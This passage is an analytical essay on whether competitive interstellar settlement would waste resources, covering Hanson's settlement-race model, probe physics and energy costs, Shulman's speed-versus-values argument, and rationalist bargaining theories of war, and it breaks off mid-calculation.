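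Orbits and fisheries also show a gap in the argument that limited budgets protect a very large prize, because a budget limits what rivals can spend but not how much damage they can do. A cheap satellite can create debris that threatens much more expensive ones, so competitors could destroy more value than they own. Settlers probably could not spoil a galaxy by accident this way, because neighbouring stars are typically light-years apart, whereas satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes through a thin, crowded shell.

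## Hanson's model of settlement without property rights

Homesteaders raced for land under a government that could have changed the rules, but if settlers travel between stars at a large fraction of the speed of light, nobody can easily get ahead of them to enforce a rule. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) therefore assumes that a star belongs to whoever lands there first, and works out what kind of settlers would come to lead the expansion.

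Hanson wrote the paper to work out what a region of space would look like after settlers had raced through it. Astronomers searching for alien civilisations relied on intuitions about how such societies behave, and he wanted to replace those intuitions with economics. People now cite the paper for a different reason, the danger that competition will waste the universe's resources.

### Oases, seeds and the leading edge

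Hanson calls places with useful resources, such as stars, "oases". Settlers send a seed to an oasis, the seed grows into a colony, and the colony launches more seeds. Some seeds break down or hit dust on the way. A seed that finds its oasis occupied is too weak to try another. In the basic model, all oases are alike, and every settler has the same technology, which no longer improves.

Suppose a colony has resources R to spend when it launches, each seed costs C, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the flight. The number of its seeds that survive is

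G = R / (C · A)

At the front, empty oases are plentiful, so every surviving seed founds a colony. In Hanson's model, settlers there move at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1 or more, counting both the time in flight and the time spent growing at each stop.

At the fastest speed, G is normally exactly 1. If colonies at the front left more than one successor each, some of their descendants could give up part of that growth for speed, by launching a little sooner or flying a little further between stops. They would overtake the others without dying out and become the new front.

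An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between how many seeds survive and how fast a lineage advances. Each colony takes 1,000 years to build 1,024 seeds. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying fail every 10 light-years. One lineage flies 50 light-years at a time, so 32 seeds survive from each colony, and it advances at 4.5 percent of the speed of light. Another flies 100 light-years at a time, so one seed survives from each colony, but it advances at 8.3 percent of the speed of light. After a million years, the second lineage is 83,000 light-years from home and the first is 45,000. A third lineage flying 110 light-years at a time would average half a surviving seed per colony and die out.

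Settlers at the front would also spend heavily on tougher seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to the square root of the original number. In the example, 32 tough seeds could replace 1,024 ordinary ones, so a colony would spend up to 32 times as much on each. In Hanson's own example, a million seeds that are twice as tough are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

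When the risk in flight is constant, even hurried settlers at the front launch only after growth at their oasis has begun to slow. Until then, waiting a little longer produces enough extra seeds to make up for the delay.

### A comparison with free entry

The condition G = 1 resembles zero profit under free entry, because lineages at the front keep trading extra descendants for speed until they have none to spare. This holds however many seeds a colony can build. Hanson remarks in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter for general readers, that whether an oasis sends out ten seeds or ten trillion, on average only one survives to settle a new oasis. Dissipation at the front is full when counted in colonies, since each colony uses everything it has available for seeds and gets one colony like itself in return.

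But G counts colonies rather than value, so G = 1 does not by itself mean zero profit. The resources R are those that a colony can use before it launches its seeds. A colony that builds its seeds from a few asteroids and leaves the star alone can satisfy G = 1, as can one that consumes the star. G = 1 also holds only at the very front. Hanson goes on to analyse a steadily moving wave, in which colonies further back leave more than one successor on average and so become more numerous as they fall behind.

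The two conditions also arise differently. A firm in a contest stops spending when another dollar would not pay for itself. Hanson's settlers reach G = 1 through selection. They start out with varied values, and some would rather stay and enjoy what they have, but after enough generations the only lineages left at the front are those that gave up everything else for speed.

In Hanson's model, each colony chooses when to launch, and how far and how fast to travel, to maximise the value of its descendants. Selection determines what the settlers value. According to the 2008 chapter, this requires enough variety among the settlers, enough generations, and personalities that stay stable from one generation to the next. Deliberate choice could produce the same behaviour if one or two of the first lineages wanted to win the race whatever the sacrifice and calculated the fastest strategy themselves.

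Whether an agreement could stop the race partly depends on whether choice or selection drives it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates races that every party would prefer to run more slowly from competition with "locust-like" values, whose holders want to burn resources as fast as possible and have no reason to bargain. He gives *Burning the Cosmic Commons* as an example of the first kind. That description fits the contests between calculating rivals in economics, and perhaps the early stages of settlement, but it fits Hanson's later settlers less well because those at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there.

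Any coordination would therefore have to come early. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson says the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, richer and more advanced expeditions can overrun those who defect. Once its growth slows, the leading settlers get too far away for anyone at home to threaten or reward them. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

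### What the fire leaves behind

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes settlers who use up the resources that support rapid growth and leave slower ones mostly untouched, so they destroy less than the title suggests. Collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to be worthwhile. Settlers who fall behind the front hurry to catch up, so they do not stay to exploit the slower resources either.

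Settlers in Hanson's model leave some resources unused, and he counted this in the model's favour because astronomers see vast resources that nobody appears to be using. One survey he cites found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of the light from each of 230 nearby Sun-like stars. In his view, a wave of alien settlers might have passed through our region long ago and left it looking much as it does now.

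He thus derives how settlers at the front behave, and from that, roughly which resources they take and which they ignore. The paper allows for slower waves of settlers with different tastes, who would live on what the first wave ignored. A second wave that set out from the same place at less than about 79 percent of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume.

The 2008 chapter adds that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources, at oases far behind the front, to settlers who stay put. Selection works only weakly against leaving such settlers behind. They could develop their own oases and then resettle the abandoned ones nearby, so a region that the race had left empty would soon be full again. They could also hold the region, because Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes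 more resources than the oasis is worth. The region's future would then depend on what these settlers happened to value.

### The missing estimate

In the 2026 discussion in which Dai proposed his two-galaxy model, a commenter named Toby pointed out that Hanson's papers do not estimate what fraction of total resources the settlers would lose. He wrote that the papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. Settlers might use up most of the starlight emitted during the race, but that is only a tiny part of all the light the stars will ever emit, and a still smaller part of the galaxy's mass and energy.

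The arithmetic supports Hanson. A front moving at almost the speed of light would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. In that time, a star like the Sun radiates less than one part in a hundred million of the energy contained in its mass. Hanson's formulas would be the same whether R stood for the energy radiated in that time or for all the energy in the star's mass.

Toby had once thought uncoordinated settlement would probably squander most of the galaxy's resources. After some thought, he lowered his credence to about 30 percent. He doubted that extra speed was worth much, given the physical limits on speed and on how quickly anyone can burn a star. He also doubted that selection would have time to work within one galaxy, since settlers could probably reach every star in one or two hops. He worried somewhat more about travel between galaxies, and he accepted that rivals might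 waste resources in other ways, such as sending ever more spacecraft to fight over each new system. He thought nobody yet had a strong argument either way, so the 30 percent is an informed guess.

### Counting the hops

The following illustration comes from neither Hanson nor Toby. Settlers spread outward from one point through evenly scattered stars, and each hop, always of the same length, takes them into a new shell of space. To reach the next shell before their rivals, they burn everything in the shell they hold before anyone else can use it. The last shell survives because the race ends there, with nothing further within reach.

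After n hops, the share of all the stars that survives is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)³

| Hops | Share that survives | Share burned | Stars burned in the last hop for each star gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | almost none | almost none |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 49% | 51% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 3% | 97% | 0.98 |

If settlers burn all they hold at every hop, the number of hops determines the loss. The last column shows why their limited budget saves a smaller share of the prize with each hop. At the second hop, they burn one star to gain seven. At the hundredth, they burn one shell to gain another that is only 2 percent larger.

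Even settlers without locust-like values could have reason to go on like this. Each new shell holds more than the old one, so a power that would win nothing without burning its own stars comes out slightly ahead by burning them. Two equal powers that did this for 100 hops would each end with 1.5 percent of the stars, whereas each would have had half if they had agreed at the start to burn nothing and split the space evenly.

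The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption that settlers burn everything. If they burn only a tenth of each shell, the loss after 100 hops is just under 10 percent, and if they burn a millionth, the loss stays below a millionth however many hops they make. Hanson's picture of untouched trunks suggests the smaller fractions.

The number of hops is just as uncertain. For everything within about 15 billion light-years, five hops of 3 billion light-years would leave 49 percent in the last shell, and 150 hops of 100 million would leave 2 percent. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one voyage. If that held between galaxies too, settlers would need some 15,000 hops, and the last shell would hold 0.02 percent. Sandberg's calculations point to fewer hops. If one solar system can send probes directly to every reachable galaxy,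 most of the race is over in a single hop, and the settlers can burn only what they held before it began.

Dai suggested an intermediate case in which direct flights might stop being practical or competitive beyond some distance, perhaps ten times the average gap between neighbouring galaxies. If settlers could also convert stars into energy quickly, colonies in the middle of the expansion would keep finding new targets worth burning resources to reach.

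### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Even if the race uses up few resources, the fastest spreaders might still end up owning almost everything. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, considered this possibility by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Locusts would have almost no advantage, because the Eudaimonians could expand just as fast until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then pursue what they cared about.

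Carrying instructions for what to do after the race would barely slow the Eudaimonians. A probe already needs enormous amounts of technical and astronomical data, and these instructions might add a billionth to that. Since data is only a small part of a probe, Shulman guessed that the instructions might reduce the Eudaimonians' speed by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Differences in the spacing of stars, or a few unlucky collisions, would affect the race far more.

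Selection needs time to magnify so small a difference, and the expansion of the universe limits how far either group can travel. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them, but all the reachable galaxies are much closer than that. Shulman also expected the Eudaimonians' goals to survive the journey, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which lets them copy information far more reliably than living things copy their genes.

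Hanson replied that this would work for a civilisation that controlled a large share of the early frontier and was patient enough to compete as aggressively as the rest, using its oases only once they were too far behind to affect the race. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

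Shulman's comparison is mainly about who gets the resources, and the Eudaimonians keep their share by burning as much as the Locusts do. In the 100-hop example, they would hold half of the 3 percent that survived. Shulman did give one reason to expect less burning, which is that fewer places are left to win as the reachable universe fills up. The Eudaimonians could therefore cut back well before the end, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases they settled. This saves more when there are only a few hops, because the last oases are then a larger part of the whole.

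Carlsmith describes a case in which copying the Locusts would lose more than it gained. Suppose burning an entire galaxy made the trip to the next one 1 percent faster. Locusts would willingly do it, but anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would hesitate. Such cases don't undermine Shulman's argument if the speed gains are small or rare, but the argument is much weaker if those gains determine who gets the next galaxy.

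### Pressure at the borders

Settlers might also avoid the race wherever they have no rivals nearby. Hanson had argued that regions would be under pressure to expand at maximum speed because each would fear falling too far behind its neighbours. In March 1998, a few months before the date on Hanson's paper, Dai asked him whether that pressure would apply only at the borders, so that each region would concentrate its resources there and its interior might stay relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) replied on a mailing list, in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for very long, but that one would have to work out a model to see.

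If two groups of settlers advance side by side on a flat front and one is 1 percent faster, the faster group will get slightly ahead and can then also spread sideways into the empty space in front of its neighbour. The boundary between them then moves sideways at about 14 percent of the speed of the front, so the slower group loses much more than 1 percent of its future territory. If the slower group's section of the front were 10,000 light-years wide, the faster group would cut it off after the front had advanced about 70,000 light-years.

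A group with a much wider section could go at its own pace in the middle for a long time, and the race might end before its neighbour reached the middle. With Shulman's handicap of one part in a trillion, the Locusts would take a strip only about 14,000 light-years wide during a journey of 10 billion light-years.

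## What extra energy buys in a settlement race

Settlers at Hanson's front give up everything else for speed, so the amount of energy they burn depends on how much speed it adds. Close to the speed of light, extra energy brings a probe to its target only slightly sooner. Whether rivals would use extra energy for such a small lead depends on how much luck affects the race, so the physics of fast travel helps determine r, the decisiveness parameter in Tullock's formula.

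### From mass to speed

Physicists describe speeds near that of light with the Lorentz factor, gamma (γ). It equals 1 for an object at rest and 2 at about 87 percent of the speed of light, and it grows without limit as the object approaches the speed of light. A probe of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light. Sandberg uses this formula to work out how fast a civilisation can send probes with the resources it has. Suppose it owns a mass R, builds a fraction f of it into probes and converts all the rest into energy to launch them.

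1. The mass left over for fuel is (1 − f)R, which gives an energy of (1 − f)Rc².
2. The probes have a mass of fR, so their kinetic energy is (γ − 1)fRc².
3. Setting the two energies equal gives γ − 1 = (1 − f)/f, or γ = 1/f.
4. The speed for a given gamma is c√(1 − 1/γ²), so v = c√(1 − f²).

The table applies these formulas to a journey of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

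| Gamma | Share of mass built into probes | Speed, as a share of light's | Fuel per tonne of probe | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86.6% | 1 tonne | 115,500 years |
| 3.7 | 27% | 96.3% | 2.7 tonnes | 103,900 years |
| 7.4 | 13.5% | 99.1% | 6.4 tonnes | 100,900 years |
| 14.8 | 6.8% | 99.8% | 13.8 tonnes | 100,200 years |

Raising gamma from 3.7 to 7.4 takes about 2.4 times as much kinetic energy and saves about 2,900 years on a trip of roughly 104,000 years. Doubling gamma again saves only 700 more. Light would take 100,000 years to cover the same distance, so no amount of energy could save more than 3,900 years compared with a gamma of 3.7.

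Sandberg's gamma of 3.7 comes from a plan in which probes reach near and far targets at the same time, with the most distant ones travelling at almost the speed of light. He calculates that a civilisation following this plan could build 27 percent of its mass into probes. His energy formula seems to give 42 percent instead, with an average gamma of about 2.4. If so, fast settlement takes somewhat less energy than he reports.

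### Braking, dust and radiation

A probe has to stop when it arrives, and any fuel it carries for braking adds to its launch mass. With a perfect photon rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into light, a probe must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload at a gamma of 2, and 19.9 times as much at a gamma of 10. Doubling gamma from 3.7 to 7.4 doubles the launch mass for each tonne of payload, from 7.3 to 14.7 tonnes. Each tonne launched also needs more energy to reach the higher speed, so delivering one tonne of payload uses up 109 tonnes of matter instead of 27, about four times as much.

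Realistic rockets do far worse. A fusion rocket would need a launch mass of about 64,000 tonnes to carry one tonne of payload at a gamma of 2. Fast settlers would therefore want other ways to stop, such as a magnetic sail that brakes against the thin gas between the stars. On a long enough journey between galaxies, the expansion of the universe is enough to slow the craft.

Dust rules out very small probes at high speeds. As an approximation, Sandberg assumes that a probe survives a collision if the impact energy is less than the energy holding the probe together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. By this rule, a 30-gram probe that might hit a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram must stay below about 13 percent of the speed of light. A 9-kilogram probe could survive hitting the same grain at a gamma of 3.7, and a 22-kilogram probe at 7.4.

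Settlers can also send spare probes, but this works only if the journey is fairly safe. If each probe faces an average of one fatal collision, settlers must launch about three for one to arrive. With ten expected collisions they must launch 22,000, and with thirty, 10 trillion. Sandberg concludes that the risk is either low enough for a few large probes or so high that settlers should make their probes as small and numerous as possible.

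Even without dust, hydrogen gas hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. At a gamma of 2, the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times as strong as sunlight at the Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a gamma of about 12. A rod one metre long with a front of one square centimetre would reach it at a gamma of 96. At that speed, the rod would finish a journey of 100,000 light-years only about five years after light that left at the same time, so two rivals with probes at this limit would be practically tied.

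Nobody has tested any of these designs. Epoch AI's July 2026 essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes how Sandberg and his co-author Stuart Armstrong reached their earlier conclusions about intergalactic settlement. They started with a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for dismantling planets, then worked through the physics. Such calculations can show that a plan breaks no known law, but a real probe may fail for reasons nobody has thought of.

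### Why luck determines decisiveness

Suppose two powers each send a probe to the same star from 100,000 light-years away, one at a gamma of 3.7 and the other at 7.4. The faster probe arrives 2,900 years earlier. If the first arrival always keeps the star, that lead decides the winner, and the contest is an all-pay auction. But probes can break down, miss their target or take a long time to build anything after landing. If the outcome depends on when each power settles the star, such delays can outweigh the lead.

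In the next table, each side's settling time is assumed to follow a bell curve, independently of the other's. The last column gives the value of r at which Tullock's formula, with kinetic energy as the effort, would produce the same odds.

| Typical variation in each side's settling time | Chance that the faster probe wins | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | almost 100% | above 200 |
| 1,000 years | 98% | 4.6 |
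| 10,000 years | 58% | 0.4 |
| 100,000 years | 51% | 0.04 |

The same probes and the same lead can therefore produce an almost perfect all-pay auction or a contest in which effort hardly matters.

r also falls as both sides speed up. When the typical variation is 10,000 years, r is about 0.7 if both powers are near a gamma of 3.7, and about 0.2 if both are near 7.4. Each further doubling of gamma cuts r by roughly three quarters, because a given percentage of extra energy saves less and less time.

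A variation of 10,000 years may be far too large. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that settlers would need about 40 years to start using a new system's resources, and the variation might be of a similar size. If so, speed is more decisive than a lottery until both powers reach a gamma of about 53, and less decisive beyond that.

This lets us estimate how much energy two equal powers would put into speed. Suppose that each sends a 1,000-tonne payload to a star like the Sun, brakes with a perfect photon rocket, and faces variation of 40 years. Each adds energy until the gain in its chance of winning, multiplied by the star's mass, is less than the extra mass it uses. If nothing else limited their speed, they would stop at a gamma of about 4 million, and each would have used roughly one part in 50 billion of the star's mass.

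This calculation is not Sandberg's, and a real probe would melt long before it reached such a speed. But it suggests that equal rivals would waste very little on speed even if they had far better materials. If a rival burned a whole star to launch one such payload, the payload would reach its target less than two trillionths of a second after light, so more energy could gain no more than that. Rivals would use up resources worth as much as the prize on speed alone only if they could win by margins that small.

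### Galaxies that only one side can reach

Extra speed helps more on journeys between galaxies, because cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Armstrong calculated for Sandberg's report that a probe launched once at half the speed of light can reach galaxies now up to 1.24 billion parsecs away. If it stops every billion years to refuel and relaunch, it can reach 2.31 billion parsecs, which puts about six times as much space within reach.

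In a rough calculation with standard values for matter and dark energy, a probe launched once with a gamma of 3.7 can reach about 42 percent of the volume that light could reach, and one with a gamma of 7.4 about 65 percent. The power with the slower probes can never reach the galaxies between the two limits, so luck does not affect who gets them. Sandberg notes that a power can permanently outrun its rivals in this way.

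A lone settler would want those galaxies too, so the energy spent reaching them is not all wasted. Refuelling also makes the difference much smaller. If both powers could keep their probes at full speed all the way, they could reach 89 and 97 percent of the volume.

### Richer, poorer and earlier racers

In Sandberg's simplest race, the richer side takes everything. The poorer side might do better by putting all its energy into reaching a few valuable targets first. The richer side can respond by concentrating its resources on the same targets and leaving others for later, but only if it knows which targets the poorer side has chosen. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and randomised strategies to be important, as they are in an all-pay auction.

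A limit on probe speed helps the side with less energy. Once both sides can send probes at the highest speed a probe can survive, extra energy cannot extend the other side's lead. That side can still use its extra energy to secure the safest targets, leaving its rival to gamble on risky ones.

A group can also reach a distant target sooner by first collecting nearby resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, group 1 starts with 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends its probes to a destination 200 light-years away at 83 percent of the speed of light. They arrive after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 55 percent of the speed of light and would take about 360 years. But if it first spreads to neighbouring stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years.

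The delay has to be the right length. After seven years, group 2 holds everything within about four light-years, which at the density in the example contains roughly one solar system's worth of resources. A probe launched earlier would be too slow to win. After 40 years group 2 would hold far more, but only 200 years would remain to cover 200 light-years, so even a probe travelling at the speed of light could at best tie. Group 1 could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself. If both groups know the strategy, they will race for the nearest stars before they race for distant ones.

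Waiting for better technology can be worthwhile for the same reason. Over a billion light-years, going faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg suggests that rivals who understand this may all wait until their technology stops improving, and then the richest wins. That gives the poorer side a reason to launch early and secretly.

Launching early can do harm besides using up energy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a race to send probes might disadvantage people who want more time to reflect. The race might also make it harder to set up protections everywhere against vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could destroy everything and that someone with few resources might be able to start.

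Sandberg finds that if the rivals are alien civilisations, the best distance to aim for depends on how common they are. Nearby space is probably unclaimed but contains little, while distant space will probably be claimed by the time a probe arrives. The most valuable targets are at about the typical distance between civilisations. If that distance is greater than any probe can travel, the civilisations are not in a race.

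### The cost of going as fast as possible

Sandberg concludes that speed itself need not waste significant resources, partly because the volume of space grows with the cube of distance. A competitor that needs ten times as much energy has to harvest a region only about 2.2 times as wide. As an extreme example, he considers probes with a gamma of 100 million, fast enough that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to create particles when it struck them. Powering these probes would take a region 464 times as wide as the one needed for a gamma of 2.

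A region 464 times as wide has 100 million times the volume. One solar system is enough to power the fleet with a gamma of 2, so the faster fleet would need at most about 100 million solar systems, or a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars. If each probe also had to carry fuel to brake with a photon rocket, the total would rise to a few parts in a million of everything within reach.

These figures assume that each power sends a modest number of probes. Sandberg acknowledges that very large numbers of probes can consume any amount of resources. He thinks sending that many makes sense only when the journey is so dangerous that most probes fail, or when competitors have already reached the speed limit and send extra probes for more chances to win.

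### More ships instead of faster ones

In the 2026 online discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Dai and Greenblatt disagreed about how much of the available resources a settlement race would burn. Strategy-stealing is the idea that people can keep their share of influence by copying whatever their rivals do. Dai pointed out that the theory assumes one side's gain is always the other's loss, and he gave Hanson's burning commons as a counterexample.

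Greenblatt thought it possible but unlikely that settlers would burn the commons. His best guess was that even without negotiation they would burn only a small fraction of their resources. As he understood it, a tiny share of those resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would not help. He said he was not very confident and had not looked into the question seriously.

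Dai replied with a passage written by a language model, which he said matched his own understanding. According to the passage, each step closer to the speed of light takes exponentially more energy, so racing settlers must convert almost everything around them into propulsion. The arithmetic does not support this. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light multiplies the kinetic energy by 3.5 and saves 910 years over 100,000 light-years. Going on to 99.99 percent multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and saves 90 more years. The energy grows without limit, but the time saved by each step shrinks much faster than the energy grows.

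A third participant made a similar objection and shared Greenblatt's guess, adding that collecting energy takes time. Most matter lies between the starting point and the furthest reachable places, and by the time a probe has stopped and begun to harvest it, the front of the expansion may already be far away.

Dai agreed that the passage was not conclusive. Speed aside, he said, a power could probably still gain by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them. He illustrated this with his two-galaxy lottery contest.

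Extra probes are much less useful when one side has a lead. Suppose a power sends a million probes to a star, and each becomes ready to claim it after a random delay that averages 1,000 years, with the same chance of becoming ready at any moment. On average, the first is ready about nine hours after arrival. If these probes arrive a year before the rival's, the rival has practically no chance, however many probes it sends. The rival could win only if something delayed all the leader's probes together, such as a shared design fault.

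The lottery is therefore most wasteful between powers that are equally far from their targets and launch at the same time. Powers that start from the same solar system are equally far from every target, so Sandberg's two groups are closer to this case than civilisations that grew up in different galaxies. But either group would also gain a great deal from launching slightly before the other, and the contest would then no longer be a lottery.

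In their 2026 exchange, neither Greenblatt nor Dai showed how many probes rivals would choose to send. Greenblatt's argument about speed was well supported, but Dai's argument about numbers would need evidence that sending more probes is still worthwhile long after thousands are on their way to every star.

### How quickly settlers could burn a star

The third participant's point about time led Dai to ask how long it takes to harvest a star. Even in a race of many short hops, settlers can fuel the next stage with the stars they win only if they can burn those stars quickly.

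At its present brightness, the Sun would take about 15 trillion years to radiate the energy contained in its mass. But one year of its light, fully collected, could accelerate 500 tonnes of probes for each of 100 billion stars to a gamma of 3.7. Settlers who relied on starlight could therefore launch many fast probes and still leave almost all of a star's mass unused.

To burn the stars themselves, settlers would need a much faster process. Dai suggested feeding matter to very small black holes, which according to theory give off their mass as radiation. Burning a star like the Sun in 1,000 years would release energy 15 billion times as fast as the Sun does, a rate comparable to the light output of the whole Milky Way. The settlers would have to direct that energy into their probes without destroying their equipment. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it isn't, the wasteful versions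 of the race are limited by how fast stars shine rather than by their mass.

### Using the prize too early

A race might also push the winners to use their resources too soon. Sandberg warns that this could waste far more than speed does, because it might lose a factor of 10^30. The number comes from his 2016 paper with Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. They proposed that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations have claimed what they want and are waiting for the universe to get colder.

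Their argument concerns the energy needed for computing. A computer that corrects its errors must erase information, and erasing one bit takes a minimum energy proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's heat. Empty space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. After more than a trillion years of expansion, it will have cooled to roughly 10^-30 degrees. Energy saved until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it could now.

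William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, discusses the related suggestion that a civilisation might get the most value by expanding to secure resources and using them much later. A power with secure claims could wait, but one that expected rivals to take its stars might use them immediately. The dissipation rate would not include this loss, because the power did not use its stars to compete. If the factor of 10^30 were correct, the loss would also far exceed any waste in the race. A power that used 99 percent of its matter on racing and saved the rest could still do 10^28 times as much computing as one that used nothing on racing but consumed all its matter immediately.

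In 2019 the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, with Hanson, published a rebuttal. They argued that a computer can transfer its waste entropy, or disorder, to any matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, instead of dumping it into the background of space. Each bit erased uses up one bit of the matter's remaining order. This rate is the same at any temperature, so waiting does not improve it, and the universe today contains vast amounts of suitable matter.

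The rebuttal removes the reason for the factor of 10^30, so that number should not go into an estimate of how much competition would waste. If order is the scarce resource, a civilisation can use it now or later with much the same result. Burning matter to launch probes is still a loss, because it uses up order that could have supported computation.

Dai suggested that rivals would have an extra reason to compete for everything if they valued matter for making black holes that absorb entropy. The entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so one hole made from two equal galaxies could hold twice as much as two holes made from one galaxy each. One power holding all the matter would therefore get more from it than two powers holding half each, unless the two agreed to pool what they had won.

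## Arming, threats and agreements between rivals

Rivals who expect to waste part of a prize by competing for it should be able to find a division that leaves them all better off. Political scientists have studied why rivals sometimes go to war instead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments that know a war will be costly do not agree on terms beforehand.

### The bargaining range

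Suppose that side A would win a war with probability p, that the winner would take a prize worth 1, and that the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. A expects to gain p − c_A by fighting, so it prefers any larger share to war. B expects 1 − p − c_B, so it would rather let A have any share below p + c_B than fight. Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between

p − c_A and p + c_B

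This interval is the bargaining range, and it is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of war. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for it with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If they dislike risk, the range is wider.

### Three obstacles to a bargain

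Fearon considers three reasons why rational rivals might fight anyway. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate them to get a better deal. If both people in the example are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy them both. The same is true whenever each puts their own chance of winning above 70 percent.

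Rivals could try to settle the disagreement by showing each other their evidence, but a power that reveals a hidden fleet to prove its strength also helps its rival target that fleet.

Rivals may also fail to agree because they cannot divide the prize, such as a throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery without a war. A galaxy with 100 billion stars is much easier to divide than a throne.

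Even so, Dai's black holes could make matter hard to divide. If the value of matter grows with the square of its amount, a power that gets half the matter gets only a quarter of the full value. A war that destroyed 20 percent of the matter would leave the winner with 64 percent of the full value, so an even chance of winning would be worth 32 percent. Both powers would rather fight than split the matter equally, and no other split would satisfy both.

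Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a better agreement exists even in cases like this. The rivals can hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. Here, a coin toss for all the matter would be worth 50 percent of the full value to each power. But the loser of the toss might fight anyway, so Powell concludes that indivisible prizes are an example of Fearon's remaining obstacle, the commitment problem. Rivals may both prefer a deal to war but be unable to rely on each other to keep it.

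Powell also thinks commitment problems explain long wars better than private information does. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually know each other's abilities well.

### When one side is getting stronger

Commitment is hardest when the balance of power is about to change. Powell models two states that share a stream of benefits and can fight for control of all of it. Suppose that they are equally strong today, that a war would destroy 20 percent of future benefits, and that both care about the distant future almost as much as the present. One will soon be strong enough to win a war 80 percent of the time.

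1. If the declining side fights today, it has an even chance of getting 80 percent of the benefits, which is worth 40 percent on average.
2. If it waits, the rising side will be able to get 64 percent on average by fighting, and will not accept less.
3. At most 36 percent would then remain for the declining side, so it attacks today.

The rising side would promise more than 40 percent to prevent the attack. But it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger, and the declining side knows this. In general, if war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, very patient rivals fight when one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If d is 20 percent, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

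In a lottery contest between two equal sides, a side that triples its strength raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. A colony that doubled in size every month would triple in about seven weeks. If one power started growing this fast shortly before its rival could, attacking might make sense for the rival only during those weeks. Bargaining would be easier once the powers' relative strength had stopped changing quickly.

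A large first-strike advantage has the same effect. If the side that attacks first wins more than 62.5 percent of the time, waiting to be attacked lowers a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points compared with attacking first.

Stars are a source of power, so a side that gives up some of them is weaker in the next round of bargaining, but this need not lead to war. Powell describes a 1996 model of Fearon's in which one side makes all the demands and the rivals never fight, as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. That side keeps taking a little more, but always leaves the other just enough that war is no better. Powers dividing a galaxy could make very small concessions. A single star system might still matter much more than the rest, as a mountain pass can on Earth. But if war destroyed 20 percent of the benefits, conceding that system would have to shift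 power by at least 25 percentage points to cause a war.

### The price of an armed peace

Rivals who avoid war may still spend much of the prize preparing for it. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) surveys models in which rivals settle under the threat of war. In a basic version, the rivals choose their arms first and bargain afterwards. The arms determine what each side could get by fighting, and so the least it will accept in a settlement. The arms also enforce the settlement, so the rivals do not need an outside authority.

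To calculate the resources such a peace uses up, suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1, r is 1, and a war would destroy 20 percent of the prize. If they settle, they share the 20 percent they save equally.

1. If the rivals have arms of e_1 and e_2, war gives the first an expected 0.8 · e_1/(e_1 + e_2), before subtracting what its arms cost.
2. A settlement gives each side what it would expect from war plus 0.1, which is half of the saving. The extra 0.1 does not depend on arms, so each side has the same reason to arm whether it expects war or peace.
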